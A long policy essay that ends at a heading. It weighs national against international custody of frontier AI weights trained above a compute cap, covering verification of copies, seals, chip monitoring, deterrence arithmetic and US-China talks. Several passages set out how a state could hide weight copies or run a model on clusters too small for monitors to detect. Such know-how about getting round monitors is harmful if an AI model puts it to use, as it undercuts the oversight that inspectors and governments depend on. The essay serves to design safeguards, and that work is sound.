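# National or International Custody of Frontier AI Weights Kept Above a Training Cap

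## What is being held, and what the choice of holder decides

Custody of a large AI model means custody of the file that contains its weights. The weights are hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, that a computer adjusted little by little as it worked through the training data. Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading these numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough specialised chips can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

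A training cap is an agreed upper limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Most proposals to limit AI development limit this quantity because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because the chips that do the work are expensive and hard to hide in large numbers.

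The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) would ban every new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to run continuously for two years to reach that cap. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or their equivalent at standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer can't stay under the cap by computing with lower-precision numbers.

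There is no consensus on where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, of which only four name a figure. MIRI's ban has the lowest, at 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10^25, and Miotti and Aguirre, in separate proposals, at 10^27. A custodian could have dozens of models to look after under the lowest cap and perhaps none under the highest, which is a thousand times larger.

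### What a cap leaves over

A training cap does not affect weights that already exist, so when it takes effect, some developers will hold models trained above the cap that nobody else may lawfully build any more. They can run these models immediately and can also train them further. MIRI's draft treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as "post-training" and bans it only above 10^23 FLOP.

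Another risk is breakout, in which a state breaks the agreement and tries to profit before others can respond. A state that already has finished weights can skip training, the slowest and most visible step. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, assumes that a frontier training run lasts 100 days, based on models such as GPT-4 and Grok-3. Loading existing weights onto existing chips takes far less time. Rivals negotiating a cap therefore have good reason to ask about old models before they sign.

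The parties could let the old models keep running, destroy them, or seal them. Destruction is a poor fit for a cap that the parties mean to lift. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes winding down such an agreement by gradually raising the cap, so a model above it this year might be under it a few years later. The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and few owners would delete one because of a temporary rule.

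Sealing means keeping the weights out of use, in storage designed to reveal whether anyone has opened it. The precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues quote figures showing that the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras in place. A seal can't stop a government from breaking it, but inspectors can see that it was broken. Weights are harder to safeguard this way because they can be copied without removing the original, whereas uranium taken from a drum is missing from it. Inspectors can therefore use a seal to check one copy from the day it was sealed, but they need another way to deal with undeclared copies.

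How badly the weights need sealing depends on what the models can do when the cap arrives. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their ordinary use to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so their draft concentrates on training. They also concede that once a model could cause catastrophe just by running, an agreement would have to control use as well. Their judgement is now dated, since GPT-5.5, from April 2026, stands about eight points above GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

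### How many models are above the line

| Cap (FLOP) | Proposed as a ban by | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 33 identified in mid-2025, with 22 more possible |
| 10^26 | none of the eight proposals | about 30 projected for the start of 2027 |
| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre | none publicly known |

The first figure is from MIRI. The second is from Epoch AI's search of developers' releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. Both are well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published a full count since. During 2024, developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 FLOP. At that pace, the 33 would have become nearly 70 by December 2026. The pace has probably increased, given that Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold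 a looming test*, that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

The 10^26 row is projected from past trends, with scenarios ranging from 10 models to 80. The last row is the least certain, because some developer may well have crossed 10^27 FLOP without saying so. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and Epoch finds that frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year. A run on that trend one year later would have used 2.5×10^27 FLOP.

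Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a model was trained with. When a developer publishes no training details, Epoch AI infers the figure from benchmark scores, and in its own tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agreement that sent over-cap models into custody would have to identify them from the developers' own records, because public evidence can't show whether borderline models exceed the cap.

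A custody scheme would also have to define what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made the second by training the first further. That is sensible for statistics, but a custodian would have to count every variant and every intermediate version the developer saved, since each is a separate file that somebody could run. Fifty models in a statistical count could easily mean several hundred files in the custodian's inventory.

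### Weights that are already public

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Copies then sit on unknown numbers of machines and in unknown numbers of countries, and no custodian can recall them. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people using such models and aim only to prevent large modifications.

Many open-weight models are above the lower caps. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 4.9×10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4.2×10^24, all by Epoch AI's estimates. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8×10^25, is also above the 10^25 line. Custody can only apply to closed models, whose weights have stayed with the developer and the firms that host them.

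The benefit of sealing is therefore limited to the margin between the best closed models and the best public ones, which currently looks small. Since January 2026, the leading open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the lag is six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. A sceptic could fairly ask whether half a year's lead justifies a treaty organisation.

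The lead would probably be worth more under a cap than it is now. These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test, so counting unreleased models could widen the gap. The gap is also short today because the followers keep training bigger models. The cap would forbid that, so they would have to catch up through better methods alone. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, developers working under a 10^24 cap would need a little over four years to match a model trained with 10^26. MIRI's draft also restricts research on training methods, which would lengthen that period.

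Anyone holding the file also needs enough chips to run it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on how countries might cope with losing access to foreign AI, notes that Moonshot recommends sixty-four or more accelerators (chips like the H100) for running its Kimi K3. MIRI's draft would put every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents under monitoring, so a thief who followed Moonshot's advice would need a cluster that inspectors are supposed to know about. The recommendation isn't a minimum, though, and a thief willing to wait longer for output might manage with fewer chips.

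### Four things inside the word "custody"

People use "custody" for at least four different things. Ownership is legal title, which determines who may sell or license the model and who can claim compensation for losing the use of it. Physical possession means having the storage in one's own building. Control of the keys is the ability to turn the encrypted file back into a working model, since encryption makes the file unusable without a secret number called the key. Authority to permit use is the recognised right to decide that somebody may unseal the model, and for what purpose.

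Some proposals already separate these for hardware. Under MIRI's draft, the owner of a small group of chips might have to move them into a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely, which would mean giving up possession but keeping title and use. Finke mentions proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. Those keys would govern chips, but the same idea applies to an encrypted file of weights.

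In a hypothetical case, a company in country A trained a model called Osprey with 2×10^26 FLOP before a cap of 10^25 FLOP came into force. Under the agreement, the company keeps legal title to the model. Staff of an international agency look after the encrypted weights in a vault in country B. Country A and its main rival, country C, each hold one key share, and nobody can decrypt the weights without both. A council of member states decides whether anyone may use the model.

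- The company goes bankrupt. Its creditors acquire title to something they cannot open.
- Country B's police storm the vault. They carry off a scrambled file. (They could also smash the storage, which takes no key at all.)
- A and C fall into each other's arms and agree to open Osprey behind everyone's back. They have the whole key and no file, unless A kept an undeclared copy.
- The council votes to let a medical project use the model, and C refuses to hand over its share. Osprey stays shut, whatever the council has decided.

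A proposal may give a council full authority by treaty, but without the keys the council can only make requests. Breakout depends on who can combine a readable copy of the weights with enough chips, and hardly at all on who owns the weights. Ownership matters a good deal for money and for whether the developer and its government will agree to the arrangement.

### From national to international custody

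National and international custody are the two ends of a range. At the national end, the developer or its home state keeps the sealed weights, normally along with ownership, the keys and control over their use, and international inspectors check the seals. At the international end, an authority created by several states takes possession of the weights. It would usually need the keys and control over use too, though it could leave ownership unchanged. Osprey falls between the two, as do most of the arrangements that negotiators might accept.

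As a precedent for international custody, Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls President Eisenhower's early suggestion of an international "nuclear bank" with control and custody of fissile material. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want developers to confine weights to a small number of physical locations, under security that another party can verify. They warn that security good enough to keep out the most capable states could take many years to build. An international vault would need that level of security as much as a company's data centre would.

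The choice of holder mostly decides who can act alone. A home state that holds the weights file and the keys can open the model whenever it likes, and its rivals have to rely on noticing in time. If an international authority holds them, the home state gives up that option, and everyone depends on the authority's staff and on the host state, the country where the vault is located.

No treaty establishes national or international custody of over-cap weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for governing computing power as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. MIRI's draft agreement would leave over-cap models running under their owners while inspectors monitor the chips. Its only rule on handing over weights applies to smaller models. For any new training run above 10^22 FLOP, a state must give the draft's international technical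 body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Since the draft bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP, apart from special exemptions, that body could collect middling models while the strongest ones stayed with the companies that made them.

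## Settling what rivals can verify about copies

The arrangements for Osprey all assume that the vault holds the only usable copy. If the company in country A kept another one, A could run the model without the vault, the council or country C's key share. The vault's location and guards would then make no difference. Negotiators should find out what rivals can check about copies before they argue over who keeps the original, because the value of any form of custody depends on the answer.

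### How easily weights copy

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives about that size for the top open models. A terabyte is 8×10^12 bits, so a network link rated at 10 gigabits per second can transfer the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A link with a tenth of that speed would need a little over two hours. Storing each weight in two bytes would double these times.

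An inspector who examines Osprey's file can't tell whether somebody copied it last year. The company's network logs might show a large transfer, but the company keeps those logs itself, and AI developers move large files all the time.

Ordinary training produces many copies of a model's weights, even when nobody intends harm. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers spread it over a group of chips. They then run many such groups side by side, each with a full set of weights and its own portion of the training data. They also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a crash loses a few hours of work instead of several weeks. A 100-day run that saved a checkpoint every six hours would produce 400. The developer deletes most of these but keeps some.

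More copies follow once the model is finished. Engineers make variants for particular uses and compressed versions that are cheaper to run. Data centres in several countries load the weights to serve customers, and backup systems copy the weights along with other files. Even an honest developer might struggle to list every copy.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". If inspectors watch the company in country A shred every drive in its building, they still don't know whether the weights remain on another drive. The company can't prove that they don't, even if it is telling the truth. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the lopsided burden of proof for negative claims among the general difficulties of checking AI agreements.

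Better record-keeping would be of limited help. Barnett points out that even if a developer keeps tamper-proof logs throughout training, somebody might still recover the weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the chips. The developer could do this far more easily than an outside thief because the chips are in its own building. Somebody might also have copied the weights out before monitoring began.

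That last possibility is a particular problem for a training cap because almost every over-cap model will predate both the cap and the inspectorate. Inspectors will therefore not have controlled any log covering the months when most of the copying took place.

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. The paper's definition includes models that could substantially help to build a more harmful successor. If such a model already exists, Barnett wants governments at least to monitor what the developer runs on its chips and to keep watching for weights leaving the premises.

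Hidden copies are as much a problem for destruction as for custody, since a state that agrees to delete its models could keep a copy just as easily as one that agrees to seal them. Both measures would still have some value, because a company could no longer run the models openly with its full staff and best data centres. A state with a hidden copy would need chips that inspectors won't ask about and people who will keep quiet, and it couldn't sell the model's services to anyone.

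### What a declaration can prove

Arms inspectors usually start from a declaration, a state's written account of what it has, which others can then check. Harack and colleagues call the state trying to show its compliance the Prover and the state examining the evidence the Verifier. In a custody agreement between rivals, each state would be both. No treaty sets out a declaration for model weights, so the five steps below are a sketch that uses tools from the literature.

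First, the company in country A lists each over-cap model and each saved version of it, along with where every file is stored and who could read it. For Osprey, that might mean one finished model, sixty checkpoints, nine variants and four compressed versions. The list isn't proof of its own accuracy, but it commits A to a claim. Any unlisted file that turns up later is a violation, and A can't excuse it as a misunderstanding about what counted as a model.

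China may find this step easier than outsiders expect. Its regulators already run a mandatory system for registering and testing models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so they have some practice at keeping inventories. But a register of models for public release could miss those that a developer kept for its own use.

The next step is to fingerprint the weights file with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into one short number (256 binary digits in the common SHA-256 version). The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. The number also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so A can safely give it to a rival.

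Inspectors should calculate the fingerprint themselves, on equipment that both sides trust, once for the readable file and once for the encrypted version that goes into storage. After sealing, they will be able to check only the encrypted version. If its fingerprint still matches two years later, the file in the vault is exactly the one declared. A match doesn't show whether other copies exist, and the fingerprint is little help in finding them, because even a slightly altered copy has a different fingerprint.

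A company could also fingerprint a weaker model and label it "Osprey." To rule that out, inspectors have to run the file before they seal it and compare its answers with answers outsiders recorded while Osprey was on sale. If the company never released the model, outsiders have no earlier answers to compare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running such tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

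The third step is to check training records, which are the best evidence of whole models that a developer has left off the list. Osprey took 2×10^26 FLOP to train. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and if training used 40% of that, Osprey needed about 58,000 chips for 100 days. Suppose the company owned 66,000 such chips at the time. The other 8,000 could have trained a second model with about 2.8×10^25 FLOP in those 100 days. That is also above the cap of 10^25, so inspectors would want to see what those chips were doing.

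In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, a verifier re-runs some of that work to check the register's accuracy, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. They propose this for new training runs, and it would work less well on old ones because no inspector was present when the company wrote the records. Even perfect records of chip use wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the weights, since copying a file takes almost no chip time.

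Interviews give more direct evidence about copies, because a person has to make each copy or set up the system that makes it. Inspectors would talk separately to the engineers who ran storage and backups, and compare their accounts with each other and with the logs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff. It compares an unapproved training run under such scrutiny to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison seems fair for training, which occupies thousands of chips for months, but less so for copying, which takes one machine, an afternoon and perhaps two people.

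The last step is a channel for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedent. How much they help to find a hidden copy depends on how many people know about it. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting the copy in a given year. If forty people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 55% a year. If five people know, the chance is 10% a year, or about 40% over five years.

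Employees need a reporting channel that leads outside the country as well as outside the company. If A's government ordered the copy, an employee who calls a government hotline is reporting the violation to the party responsible. The agreement would need to exempt reports sent abroad from secrecy laws, and even then a witness with family at home may stay silent.

A state that completes all five steps gives rivals strong evidence about the files it has declared and makes it hard to hide an entire model. But it gives them only modest evidence that no extra copies exist, and states have submitted incomplete declarations before, as Syria did with its chemical weapons.

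### What checking costs the state that submits to it

Most of these steps show a rival something it would like to know. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance may also make a state less secure. A fingerprint reveals nearly nothing useful to a rival, but interviews with engineers could reveal a good deal. The engineers know how to train models efficiently, and a cap makes that knowledge more valuable because developers can't use more computing power instead.

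Two arms control precedents show that rival states will accept intrusive inspection when they want an agreement badly enough. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Harack and colleagues add that new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. These precedents are less encouraging about copies of weights, because a missile is large and has to be built individually, while a copy can cross a network in 13 minutes.

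### Watching the chips as well as the files

A hidden copy is useless until somebody loads it onto chips, which inspectors can count. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about the computing done in data centres are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. If they are right, rivals may be able to detect the use of a copy well before anyone can prove that no copy exists.

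How reassuring this is depends on how many chips a cheater needs. Barnett argues that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that a dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. But Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on sixty-four accelerators, which suggests that a cheater may need more than a few chips. The number also depends on how many copies the cheater wants to run. A government that wants thousands of copies doing research around the clock needs a large data centre, but one that wants a single copy to look for weaknesses in a rival's networks may not, and chip monitoring would probably miss that copy.

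### When hiding a copy pays

The simple algebraic model below illustrates how good detection has to be. Its numbers are invented, and no published study supports it.

A state is deciding whether to keep an undeclared copy. Let d be the probability that others find the copy before the state gets any benefit from it. Let G be the gain if they don't, meaning the value of using the model until rivals catch up. Let L be the loss if they do, including sanctions and the collapse of the agreement. A state that declares everything gets zero. A state that hides a copy can expect

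(1 − d)G − dL.

This is greater than zero when d is smaller than G/(G+L). Hiding a copy therefore pays unless

d > G/(G+L).

| Gain (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.25 |

If the loss from being caught is 6, deterring a violation that gains 2 requires a better than one-in-four chance of detection, and deterring one that gains 6 requires better than one in two. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so tripling the loss offsets tripling the gain.

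Inspectors might reach such figures by combining several checks. Suppose that interviews, training records and chip monitoring each had a 20% chance of exposing a copy. If the three were independent, at least one would succeed 49% of the time, which is comfortably enough for the first row of the table but just too low for the second. They probably aren't independent, because a government that tells few people about a copy and hides the chips weakens all three checks at once.

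Raising the penalty also hurts honest states when inspectors make mistakes, so it is not as easy a solution as it looks. If an honest state is falsely accused with probability f and suffers the same penalty L, honesty is worth −fL and the condition becomes d > (G + fL)/(G + L). With G = 2, L = 6 and a 10% rate of false accusations, the required detection probability rises from 0.25 to 0.325. Ordinary training leaves behind so many stray copies that inspectors will surely find some that nobody meant to hide. A sensible agreement would give developers time to report forgotten files without punishment.

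The inequality also assumes that governments weigh gains and losses on the same scale. Lawfare describes participants in the AI race who believe the winner will rule the world, and argues that second place could mean annihilation if war came. A leader who thinks this way may put G at 60. Detection would then have to succeed more than 90% of the time, which no combination of the checks above seems likely to achieve.

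### Does handing over the weights make cheating more tempting?

The inequality supports a respectable argument for national custody. Suppose that country C has a model as capable as Osprey, and that each country keeps its sealed weights at home. If A secretly runs a hidden copy of Osprey, C will eventually notice the effects, break its own seals and respond with an equal model. A's advantage is brief, so G might be 2. Now suppose that both countries have instead handed their weights to an international authority. C has no weights at home to respond with, so A's advantage lasts longer and G might be 6. Deterring A now requires a detection probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, but inspectors are no better at detecting hidden copies.

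Transfer may also shrink the loss, L, because part of what a cheater fears is the rival's reopened model. If transfer also cut L from 6 to 4, the requirement would be 0.6.

Publicly handing over its best models is poor evidence that a government means to keep the agreement. A government that has secretly kept copies loses only some convenience, while an honest one loses the ability to run the models. Rivals who nonetheless take the transfer as a sign of commitment have less reason to hide copies of their own.

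The reply gets stronger if the transfer comes with concessions that would hurt a government that had secretly kept a copy, such as giving inspectors free access to storage engineers or surrendering chips that could run the model. Transfer might also improve detection indirectly, because employees who have watched their government publicly hand over the weights know that any remaining copy is illegal, and some may be readier to report it.

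G also need not rise as far as 6. The authority could promise to return C's weights if A broke the agreement, which would bring A's gain back towards 2, provided the authority acted quickly and didn't need A's consent. It could also penalize cheating more heavily, since a state that deceives an international body has deceived all its members. Even with G at 6, an L of 18 would bring the threshold back to 0.25.

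The argument is sound, but it considers only one way of cheating, hiding a second copy. Anyone designing a transfer has to answer it, especially when rivals have models of similar quality and the authority is slow to give anything back. However, a state that keeps its sealed weights at home has less reason to hide a second copy partly because it can always break into the first.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

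The United States and China would have to agree on all this before anyone else's agreement mattered much, and their public talks haven't covered it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The first summit, in Beijing in May, led to a trade council but apparently no agreement on AI.

The September summit in Washington produced two small commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published versions, which are nearly identical. The countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted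 to preserve American leadership.

Both sides had modest expectations for the November round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected negotiators to work on a common grading of AI risks and on rules for reporting incidents. The commentary called for the rules to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing models before release. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

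At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump then told NBC they hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The most definite result was an understanding, which Bessent announced the next day, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

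It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has taken place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Nothing on the published agenda concerns model weights, custody or inventories. The incident channel is the closest thing to a starting point, because a government reporting a stolen or runaway model has to say something about which model it was and where the copies went. But those reports would be voluntary and made after the event, whereas a declaration would require governments to give the same information in advance, for every model, and let inspectors check it.

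### How the American lead changes what each side fears

The hiding inequality looks different when one country's models are better. The strongest closed models are American, and many of the best Chinese models have public weights, which nobody can seal. A joint declaration would therefore consist mostly of American files. American negotiators could complain that they were opening their laboratories while China had little to show in return. Chinese negotiators could reply that they were accepting a cap that stopped them from catching up, trusting a promise that the United States had put its better models away.

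If Osprey is well ahead of any model in country C, C's own sealed model is a weak answer to a hidden copy of Osprey. A's gain from cheating may then be near 6 wherever the sealed weights are, and C needs a detection probability above 0.5 to deter A. A has less to worry about from C's models. If a hidden copy of C's best model would gain C only 1, a detection probability above 0.14 is enough to deter C. The weaker party therefore needs much better inspection than the stronger party does, and it also has more reason to insist that the stronger party's weights leave the country. The argument that transfer raises the temptation to cheat is much weaker in this case, because C's sealed model does little to deter A wherever it is held.

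A's real fear is that C's intelligence service stole Osprey's weights before the cap. C would then have an undeclared copy of the better model, and could gain as much from hiding it as A could from hiding one. A's declaration would not reveal the theft, and A may not know about it. A full search for copies of an American model would therefore have to include China, and vice versa.

Because of the American lead, Washington may also conclude that it needs no agreement. Scher and Thiergart allow that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strict chip controls and very strong security for weights preserved that lead. In *America First*, mtslive argues more bluntly that only the United States can produce a frontier model, so it has to coordinate with China only if China might otherwise overtake it. Bessent similarly said after Shenzhen that American laboratories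 needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the summit.

This reasoning depends on the size and durability of the lead. The lead over the best open-weight models is only a few months, and the Carnegie Endowment considers even the American lead in testing and safeguards "far from guaranteed". A country that expects its advantage to shrink does better to negotiate while it still has something to trade. Waiting also makes copies harder to verify, because developers keep finishing models whose early history no inspector has seen.

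Developers could reduce that problem now, without a treaty. A company that fingerprints its checkpoints and its storage and training logs as it creates them, and deposits the fingerprints with a third party the same day, could later prove that it hadn't rewritten those records since. Inspectors still couldn't be sure that the records were complete, but they would at least be questioning engineers about a log made at the time rather than one the company had put together for the negotiations.

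## Leaving the weights in place under international inspection

Under national custody, Osprey stays in country A under seal, and foreign inspectors check the seal. Country A would probably accept this arrangement more readily than any other, because it doesn't have to send its most valuable software across a border. The seal can reveal that A has opened the model but can't stop A from opening it, so most of the design work goes into making sure that rivals find out quickly.

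No treaty or published draft contains a procedure for sealed weights. The sketch below starts from nuclear inspection and adds rules that MIRI's draft agreement sets for chips. It also draws on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes how states could check what large data centres are doing.

### The procedure, from site to report

The parties start by choosing a site. The developer's own data centre is the worst candidate, because it is full of chips that can run the model. A better site has no AI chips and no data line to the outside, so anyone taking Osprey would have to carry it out past a camera. Inspectors also need to be able to get there quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that they should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and the same limit would suit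 a vault. Inspectors then compare the building with its plans, preferably during construction, and look for hidden rooms and cables. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants, and Baker and colleagues suggest it for data centres.

Next, A's engineers encrypt the declared file on a computer that both sides have examined. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for private computations, and a very small one would be enough here. Inspectors record the encrypted file's fingerprint and watch the engineers write it to storage. Magnetic tape would be a sensible choice. One current cartridge holds 18 terabytes, manufacturers rate tape for about thirty years, and reading a terabyte takes some 40 minutes on a tape drive, compared with a few minutes on a fast solid-state drive. The engineers should make at least two cartridges in case one fails. As long as A alone holds the key, encryption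 protects Osprey from thieves but doesn't restrain A.

The inspectors then seal the safe. A loop of optical fibre carrying light works well as a seal, since cutting the loop interrupts the light and a recorder logs the time. Cameras cover the safe and the door. Baker and colleagues count cameras as a supplement to other checks, because a determined state can get round them. They also note that IAEA inspectors read such devices on site, under the owner's supervision, since sending the data out could create security problems.

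That practice suits uranium, which takes a long time to turn into a weapon. With weights, inspectors could learn of a break-in a month late. The seal should therefore transmit a short coded message every minute to confirm that it is intact. The message would reveal nothing about the model, and if A cut the line, the missing messages would set off the alarm.

Someone has to respond to that alarm. The draft's Article VII requires continuous on-site verification at every declared chip cluster, at first by inspectors with physical access. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Keeping two people in a vault day and night would take a staff of about ten, allowing for shifts and leave. An agency could save money by sending inspectors only occasionally, but it would then depend heavily on the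 automatic signal. If the signal failed and inspectors visited on random days, once a month on average, a break-in would have an 84% chance of going unnoticed for five days and a 36% chance of going unnoticed for thirty.

Article VII also makes an exception for sites that matter to national security, where the draft's technical body can rely more on automatic devices and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues have in mind military and intelligence data centres, and they admit that unequal rules may look unfair. The exception would work badly for weights, because a government that plans to unseal Osprey one day has a strong reason to store it on an army base. A custody agreement should keep sealed weights out of such sites, even if the host's security services dislike having foreign inspectors anywhere else.

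### Watching the chips

The seal covers only the declared copy, so inspectors also have to watch the chips that could run that copy or a hidden one. Under the draft, each state registers every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors can measure a cluster's power use, heat and network traffic, and re-run some of its declared work. If they still can't tell whether the chips are being used for something forbidden, the owner has to switch them off.

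Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips run. Taps on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange, and sensors could measure power use for comparison with the declared work. The remaining layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

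They designed these layers for projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, and they warn that four of the six probably won't work against someone running a frontier model on a small scale. Too few people would know about such an operation for whistleblowers, interviews or spies to be reliable, and its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, a 1% error amounts to 100 chips, enough to run six copies of Osprey on sixteen chips each.

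The remaining options, on-chip features and cable taps, both need much more research before anyone should trust them against a capable state. If they worked, they could do more than detect misuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that a model's weights might stay encrypted everywhere except on chips with built-in monitoring.

### Short-notice inspections and the two vetoes

Rivals will sometimes suspect an unlisted building. Article X of the draft allows challenge inspections, which require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country must accept up to twenty of these inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the team.

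The visits also need the consent of the draft's Executive Council, which takes all positive decisions by consensus. The United States and China are its founding members, and either can veto the technical body's decisions, so neither would have to admit a challenge inspection it opposed. They are also the two countries most likely to have models above the cap.

Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing. The convention's rule is the better model for sealed weights. Better still, the agreement could let inspectors enter a declared vault at any hour without a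 council's approval.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it and governments decide what to do. The draft gives the United States and China everything the technical body learns, unfiltered, which at least stops officials from withholding bad news. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" that range from sabotage to military strikes. An accused council member could block all of these measures.

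Other states may take protective actions without waiting for the council, but only against work on superintelligence that violates the draft. Running an old model like Osprey might not count as such work, since the draft deliberately leaves such models in use. A custody agreement would have to state explicitly that opening a seal is a violation.

Many alarms will be false, because cables fail and cleaners accidentally knock equipment. For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the site, then use more intrusive methods. In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the state turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. They should make that demand first when a seal is broken, because it would stop a state that had broken the rules from using any chip inspectors can see, while a state with an innocent explanation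 would lose a day's computing.

### How long a breakout takes

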